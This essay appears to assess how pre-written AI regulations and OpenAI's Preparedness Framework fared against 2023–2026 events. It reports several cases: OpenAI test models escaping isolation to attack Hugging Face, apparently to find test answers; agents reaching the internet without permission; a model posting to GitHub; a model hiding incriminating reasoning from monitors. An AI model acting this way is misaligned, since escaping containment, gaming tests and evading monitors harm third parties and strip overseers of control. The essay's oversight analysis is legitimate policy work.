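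The Pentagon's AI oversight office, which would support such reviews, had 70% fewer staff than it needed, according to a GAO audit reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The directive requires every AI-enabled weapon to follow the department's plan for responsible AI, but nearly half of that plan was unfinished, and the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

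## AI laws and product rules written before the systems arrived

The Pentagon's directive covers weapons, so the targeting program that mattered most at Minab probably fell outside it. The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, published in April 2021, had a similar gap. It sorted AI systems by intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. For most chatbots, it would have required only that users know they were talking to a machine.

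Sorting by use has an advantage, because a rule about fair hiring stays current when engineers find a new way to build the software. But a language model that can screen applicants, write code and discuss an illness has no single intended use. The draft let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, but that helped little with a model people could use for almost anything.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), EU governments and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the law. The think tank CERRE (2025) attributes the addition to models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. However, OpenAI had already released GPT-3, another general-purpose language model, in 2020. The Commission's drafters could therefore have noticed that an existing system did not fit their categories, without having to imagine a new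 kind.

Under the final Act, published in July 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

### What the number 10²⁵ assumed

To decide which models carry the heavier duties, legislators chose *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments:

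6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 exceeds. Recital 111 says such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The European Commission said this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which came from "a handful of companies" at the time.

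*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best case for this approach. More compute has generally meant more ability and more risk, outsiders can verify the amount used, and developers know it early, so regulators can act on a model before it exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that the model is not risky, and the Commission can extend the rules to models below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute only as a first filter of this kind.

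The filter works well only if the most advanced models stay close to the threshold, and they are now far above it. The table compares the EU's threshold with the higher one that President Biden chose in 2023.

| | 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 10²⁶ operations (US) |
|---|---|---|
| First known model above it | GPT-4, 2023 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| Number by mid-2025 | At least 33 | A few |
| Forecast for the start of 2027 | | About 30 |
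| Forecast for the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The count of 33 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which could not rule out another 22 models. Twelve developers made the 33. The true number of models is now higher because the newest on the list date from mid-2025. The forecast for 2027 is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and covers only notable models. The forecasts for 2028 are from Kumar and Manning (2025), who gave ranges they were 90% confident would contain the true figure.

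Raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to the American level of 10²⁶ would help only briefly. Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. By early 2027, roughly as many models may exceed 10²⁶ as had exceeded 10²⁵ by mid-2025.

### When less compute buys more ability

Compute has also become a worse guide to ability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) warned that the threshold was being undermined by more efficient training, *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the extra computation then happens when somebody asks a question, and it doesn't count as training.

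Epoch AI's list shows how badly the threshold can sort models. The list includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but none from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model drew intense attention in January 2025. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably fall below the threshold.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the compute threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly placed the model above the threshold. The developer knows the real figure, but the Commission has to trust the developer or find a way to check.

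Growing budgets push ordinary models above the compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better methods keep some very capable models below it, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can fix both problems, so the Commission's power to pick out individual models matters more than the threshold does. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection for the Commission, suggests a way to account for how widely people use a model. That would cover a popular model with modest compute, but not a dangerous one with few users.

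The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, whereas the model used by Fannie Mae's regulator was cumbersome to change. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek had led EU policymakers to consider an update. That October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold in another study for the Commission. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

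The American threshold was in force for a much shorter time. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no known model had reached. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first to pass it, but xAI released Grok-3 a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order covered models still in training, so xAI may briefly have been required to report on Grok-3. Apart from that possible case, the threshold was never applied, so there is no record from which to judge how well it worked. California's SB 53 uses the same number and also requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks.

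Starting below the frontier, as the EU did, creates more paperwork at first because developers of existing models have to comply. It also gives the regulator some practice before the models it is most concerned about arrive.

### A duty to write scenarios

The AI Act does not specify how to assess a systemic risk. Developers can use the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in 2025, as a guide. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

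The safety chapter requires companies to develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could lead to harm, and to use those scenarios when they analyse the risk. Companies must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define levels of risk in advance and estimate when their future models will reach the next level.

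However, the company writes its own scenarios and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be. An auditor can easily check that a loss-of-control scenario exists, but would find it much harder to tell whether the company chose an escape route it had already blocked.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these rules because it combined loss of control with a cyberattack, two risks the Code had named a year earlier. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, access models, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday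 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public, so a company may have to comply even while it is only testing a model. This matters a great deal for oversight of escapes, because a developer usually tests a model's most dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it.

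*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Commission probably had to ask how many because the duty to report serious incidents had not given it a full account. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

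The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which drafters had planned from the start, have been delayed. Companies with such systems were supposed to follow technical standards that European standards bodies would deliver by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, legislators postponed the high-risk rules in May 2026, partly because the standards were missing. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Some of the rules will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028, three years after the chapter that legislators added later began to apply.

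### An imagined therapist at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and it sometimes describes hypothetical products and asks how it should oversee them. Its April 2019 discussion paper covered algorithms that change after they go on sale. The existing rules required a new review for any significant change, which suited devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than programs that manufacturers want to retrain every few months.

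One of the paper's hypothetical products was an alarm for patients in intensive care. The manufacturer could retrain it to give fewer false alarms and release the update without another review, as long as it used a method the FDA had already approved. If the manufacturer claimed that the new version could predict a crisis, it would need another review, because doctors would then be using the alarm for a new purpose.

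This idea became the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The move from a hypothetical product to a binding procedure took less than six years. None of the AI tabletop exercises has led nearly as clearly to a binding procedure.

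A plan of this kind works best when the manufacturer knows what it will want to change. But a manufacturer may build a generative AI product on another company's language model, and the product's behaviour may change when that company updates the model. The FDA returned to this problem in November 2025, when it asked an outside committee about generative AI for mental health. It had to invent a hypothetical device because none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

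The hypothetical device was a program that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. A doctor would prescribe it to an adult with major depression who kept refusing to see a therapist, and the patient would use it alone at home. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the ways the manufacturer then hoped to expand its market.

| Version of the device | What the committee wanted |
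|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | A full medical evaluation first, a plan for emergencies, and a quick way to reach help |
| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Use in mild cases only, proof that it works as well as supervised treatment, and a check that the user really has a diagnosis |
| Diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, large trials, and a way to stop or call for help when it is unsure |
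| Diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| For people aged 21 and under | Large trials with specialists in that age group, and continuous oversight by clinicians |

The committee considered every non-prescription version much riskier than the first, and the one for several conditions the riskiest. Because each step removes one more safeguard or adds one more task, the answers show how much the committee thought each safeguard reduced the risk. Poudyal's scenarios for universities used levels of autonomy in much the same way.

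Some of the committee's answers are nearly ready to use as requirements. It did not want trials to compare the device only with people on a waiting list, who get no treatment and so make almost any therapy look good. It also wanted trials to count how often the device missed signs of danger. Other answers need more work, such as "high" agreement with clinicians, which could mean 80% or 99%. A manufacturer can't design a trial until someone sets the figure.

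Experts at the meeting disagreed about how to oversee a device that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought such a device would be nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team had built a therapy chatbot and tested it in a randomised trial, wanted developers to do the continuous testing and the FDA to audit their methods. Two speakers from MIT preferred to let independent researchers and patients test the models directly, for example by simulating a crisis. Jacobson's proposal would require the least from the agency, but it relies on developers to report their own failures.

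The invented device had a limitation that matters more than any of these answers. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available chatbots, but several speakers told the committee that these were what people were actually using for psychological support. Some chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed therapists, and two researchers said that general-purpose language models had already been linked to harm. A company can also face much lighter rules by selling an app for "wellness" instead of treatment. The maker of one such app argued that these products carry little risk, but Zuckerman replied that a user with mild problems may quickly reach a crisis.

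The FDA could therefore write excellent rules for prescription devices while most people confide in a program that those rules don't cover. The Commission's 2021 draft had the same weakness, since both regulators started from a product's intended use. If unregulated chatbots do turn out to need such rules, nobody will be able to say the need was missed, because the speakers put it on the record in 2025.

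### The robotaxi that pulled over

One of the speakers suggested that health regulators borrow the levels of automation that engineers use for cars. SAE, an engineering society, first published them in 2014, when almost nobody outside a test programme had ridden in a car that drove itself. At levels 0 to 2 a person must watch the road, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3 the car drives but may alert the person to take over. A level 4 car needs no help within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere.

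The levels have lasted because they describe who is responsible for driving and do not depend on how the car works. They don't measure safety, so a level 4 car can drive less safely than a careful person in a level 0 car.

In 2012, California passed one of the earliest licensing laws for self-driving cars. Test cars needed a trained driver ready to take control. Before offering the cars to the public, a manufacturer had to certify, among other things, that a car could come to a complete stop if its technology failed and nobody took over. The car also had to record its sensor data from the moments before a collision. Legislators paid much more attention to breakdowns and to finding the cause of a crash than to what the car should do after hitting someone.

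On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024). An engineering firm's analysis, summarised in Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

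Pulling over is usually right after a minor crash, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The engineers had apparently prepared for this common case, and the software did not distinguish the rare one from it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as describing the defect as a risk that the car might try to leave traffic after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for new software that would keep them where they were in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023).

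Rule-makers could have written a useful requirement without foreseeing this chain of errors. For example, a hypothetical rule could require a driverless car to stay still after any collision until it has located whatever it hit or a person has checked the scene. The rule would delay some traffic, but like a reactor's containment building, it would work no matter which part had failed.

Regulators had done better on reporting. Since 2021 an NHTSA order had required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and Cruise reported this one. But Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise hired a law firm, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. By Cruise's account, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the car dragging her when they briefed officials the next day, but had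 not mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find evidence establishing that they meant to mislead anyone. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions, and that General Motors and Cruise were both clients of the firm.

The duty to report was in place, but it was too easy to comply with badly. A rule requiring the full video, up to the car's final stop, would have left less to what staff chose to mention.

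The table scores the requirements that have met a real test.

| Requirement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations | Missed in the 2021 draft, then added before the law applied |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Original deadline of August 2026 | Unworkable by that date, because most standards were not ready |
| EU duty to manage and report systemic risks | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Right, if the Act covers models under test, though the Commission could not yet enforce it |
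| Crash reports for automated cars | Cruise collision | Right, although the early accounts were incomplete |
| Staying still after hitting a person | Cruise collision | Missed |

### Asking insurers to price an imaginary disaster

These regulators asked what might go wrong and who should be responsible, but did not ask specialists to price each scenario. In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit) proposed that American insurers have specialists price AI scenarios, as they already do for terrorism.

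After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law requiring certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. The government pays most of the losses above a threshold and may later recover much of the money through a surcharge on premiums. Insurers had almost no past attacks from which to estimate losses, so each year since 2016 the Treasury has published a detailed scenario of a hypothetical attack and asked every sizeable insurer in the programme what it would cost. Insurers have been required to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do.

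In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud services return within 168 hours. Each insurer then works out its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of them the government would pay. An earlier scenario, about an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

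Carpenter and colleagues argue that wargames about AI end with a story, whereas insurers could estimate the resulting loss, and that underwriters are used to making such estimates with their own money at stake. They also expect this work to calm some fears, because insurers would give less weight to the least plausible disasters. They answer the objection that an AI catastrophe could spread far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios by arguing that its damage would still resemble events insurers already study, such as a large cyberattack. They add that in 2001 few people thought terrorism was insurable.

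The first reply is convincing for a cloud outage but much less so for a loss of control with no natural end. The argument about money at stake also has a gap, because insurers have a reason to price terrorism carefully when they must sell cover for it, but would lose nothing by guessing if they only had to fill in a form about AI. Many might also buy their estimates from the same model. The analytics firm Moody's is already developing a tool for the terrorism exercise, and 700 insurers using one model would provide much less information than 700 independent estimates.

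Insurers would estimate something close to L, the loss that a requirement would avoid in the earlier formula for deciding whether to prepare. They would not estimate p, the chance of the event, because the Treasury tells them to assume that it happens. A single total would overstate L, since no safeguard prevents the whole loss. The Treasury could get closer by asking for two estimates, one with the safeguard and one without. For example, if insurers estimated that a cloud outage would cost $50 billion if it lasted a week and $15 billion if it lasted a day (both figures are invented), a rule that reliably shortened the outage from a week to a day would avoid a $35 billion loss if the attack came.

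CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of real AI incidents, because insurers cannot set prices without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are. EconoFact also reports that insurers doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data. Such a database is compatible with the use of hypothetical scenarios, since it would cover frequent small failures and the scenarios would cover rare large ones.

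CSIS also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify what customers were doing, so insurers could price the risk but could do little to reduce it. The same could easily happen with AI insurance. An insurer that cannot inspect a developer's logs cannot offer a discount for keeping them properly, though it can still charge more for covering a dangerous model.

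## OpenAI's capability thresholds against events

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be, while OpenAI's rules depend on what a model can do in tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is a set of if-then commitments that defines levels of dangerous ability and commits the company to safeguards at each one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for models covered by the EU law, confirms that the older framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had reached the highest level for hacking, so events have now tested promises the company made before any such model existed.

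### Two versions of the promise

According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, the 2023 version called for OpenAI to test for dangerous abilities at least once per doubling of *effective* training compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. The post's author hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds. Other early readers were more positive. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that there were separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the planned safety drills, which would check how well the company coped with emergencies.

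The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025. It tracks a risk only if the risk meets five criteria:

- AI could plausibly cause the harm.
- OpenAI can test for the ability involved.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
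- It would strike at once, or nobody could prevent or repair it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research met all five.

The second criterion keeps OpenAI from making unworkable rules, but it also excludes dangers that nobody can measure yet. In 2023 the company tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and to carry out a multi-step operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. The revision moved both abilities to a list of research topics without thresholds because OpenAI thought it did not understand these threats well enough. Fifteen months later, its models attacked Hugging Face over several days without human direction.

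For cyberattacks, the 2025 version has two levels.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them | Protect the model with strong security during development, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
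| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI did not say what a Critical standard would require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, pointed out this gap at the time. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

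A company that leaves the standard unwritten loses much of the benefit of deciding early, because it has to write the standard when a valuable model is nearly finished. Still, there was a reason to wait, since a standard written in 2025 for a model nobody had seen could easily have been wrong.

Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes that decision after a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, although the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI has not invoked this clause in any of its statements about the model that reached Critical.

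### Two early arrivals at High

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use other software for a customer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. This was the kind of buffer that Karnofsky had recommended. It is too early to say whether the safeguards were needed.

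In December 2025, OpenAI began to plan as though any new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported this assumption and a new advisory council of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so the assumption gave it about two months to prepare. That rating may also have been a precaution.

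### A dangerous test without its own safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what they could do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described this as an unprecedented cyber incident. An internal research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, also took part.

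The harm was far below the framework's definition of severe, so OpenAI had not strictly promised to prevent it. But OpenAI had identified the hazard in the 2025 text, warning that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

The framework had also called for this kind of test, using versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that the results would show what a determined attacker could achieve. It did not specifically require OpenAI to monitor such a model during the test. OpenAI had to protect High models with general security measures, including isolation, and it did isolate the ones it tested. The stricter duty to guard against a model's own misbehaviour applied to large-scale internal use, not to tests.

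OpenAI had put its monitoring where it expected trouble, covering most of its staff's use of AI coding agents and many of its main training runs. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

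If that explanation is correct, the rule was circular. OpenAI decided how closely to watch a model by estimating its abilities, and the purpose of the test was to improve that estimate. A better rule would apply before the result is known. For example, it could require staff to contain and monitor a model as if it had the dangerous ability being tested for, until the test is over. This would take more resources, but nobody would have to guess the model's abilities correctly beforehand.

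OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

A team at OpenAI had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that discovery was, and testing soon resumed. The 2025 framework had lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuously testing the safeguards. A drill about a strange message on a server might have revealed that staff did not know when to raise the alarm.

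OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened, within narrow limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The prosaic failures still matter for anyone writing requirements, because a working monitor and a clear rule about whom to tell would help whatever the models' motives.

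After the attack, OpenAI repeated the test conditions and found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the safeguards on released models made a real difference, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### From warning to release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached this conclusion the night before, and that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had also told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing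 one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. In expert-led assessments, it had also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI described only a few in detail, so it seems to have chosen the more cautious rating when in doubt.

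This threshold was more workable than sceptics might have expected. Testers can give a model a copy of a real browser and see whether it breaks in, whereas they cannot ask novices to build a real biological weapon. The rating came 25 days after the first warning. But such a realistic test is dangerous, as OpenAI had learned in July.

OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. By then the company had paused several kinds of work, some because of the July attack rather than the threshold. Most of the details are in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

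| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | From July, until each type of work met new rules | The attack |
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks | The attack |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical rating |
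| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |

In July OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI reported that these pauses were costly. Its new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But development never stopped completely. Smaller training runs continued, as did any work on Astra that already met the new rules, and safety research was given priority in moving to the more secure systems.

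Whether this kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Under a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had specified a full Critical standard. Under a looser one, OpenAI could continue any work that met the stricter controls it specified on 7 August. The looser reading is reasonable, since a complete halt could also have stopped the research needed to make Astra safe, but the framework made no exception for such research.

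On 7 August, Astra was only possibly Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and, in the same statement, declared its safeguards good enough for release. So it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the halt was written for. This doesn't mean that OpenAI delayed the rating on purpose, and it had acted on the suspicion in the meantime. But a company that controls both decisions could use the same sequence to avoid a halt. The promise would be stronger if it took effect as soon as the company could not rule out the Critical level.

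Critics doubted the restraint would last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the norm fragile and noted there was no referee.

### Who judged the safeguards

OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and its evidence for releasing Astra was a series of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the July test, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

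Both results are encouraging, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve trick requests, so OpenAI was relying on other safeguards to catch those. The zero is less reassuring because OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to follow security restrictions, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of violation without learning to avoid others.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a more serious weakness. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had responded to the July attack largely by expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning, but that monitoring was now less reliable for Astra, the model that most needed monitoring.

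OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These evaluations could inform the decision but could not block it. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own flaws.

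During these events, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which states that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added a note of OpenAI's denial above its otherwise unchanged article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

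Both accounts describe senior staff with separate responsibility for each kind of risk, but they differ over whether those people still form a team. According to The Next Web, specialists who work beside the engineers may get warnings acted on sooner, but a single team is easier to hold responsible. The framework gives the formal decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, so the reorganisation did not change who could approve Astra. It could still have affected the quality of the advice those decision-makers received.

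### Verdicts on the framework

| Requirement | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for models rated High in biology | In force since July 2025, with no public case that tests the need for them | Too early to judge |
| Safeguards before releasing a model rated High in hacking | In force from February 2026; models tested without them attacked Hugging Face | Right, according to OpenAI's own tests |
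| Strong security for High models during development | In force, but the models got through it | Right, but too weak |
| Monitoring models during tests of dangerous abilities | The framework set no specific duty | Missed |
| Safety drills | Promised in 2023 and given a lower priority in 2025; staff did not pass on early warnings effectively | Right but not acted on, if drills would have helped |
| Safeguards during development at Critical, with a halt until OpenAI specifies them | OpenAI paused some of the work | Right, but only partly followed |
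| Updating the framework before a model reaches Critical | OpenAI promised a revision on 18 August, after the warning about Astra | Right but not acted on |

The verdict of "missed" is debatable, because the framework's appendix listed monitoring and restricted internet access among possible safeguards. But the list was only illustrative, and OpenAI did not have to use any of the safeguards in a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the framework was not much of a commitment, because it stated no level of assurance for the safeguards. The monitoring gap supports that criticism.

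The last verdict is the clearest because OpenAI had almost 16 months between the 2025 revision and the warning about Astra to write the missing standard. It had also seen its models reach High in hacking six months before that warning. The threshold itself was useful, since it led the company to test for the right ability and slow down when the results were alarming.

### Writing the standard afterwards

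OpenAI has since filled in some of what was missing. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. At that point, 25 days after releasing a Critical model, OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

By then another incident had tested OpenAI's new monitoring. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it added two independent barriers.

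This was far better than in the spring, when the company took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But in August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the work if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, staff took about five times as long as the limit allowed.

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do in research. It can also stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. This faster switch would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came from people deciding whether to use it.

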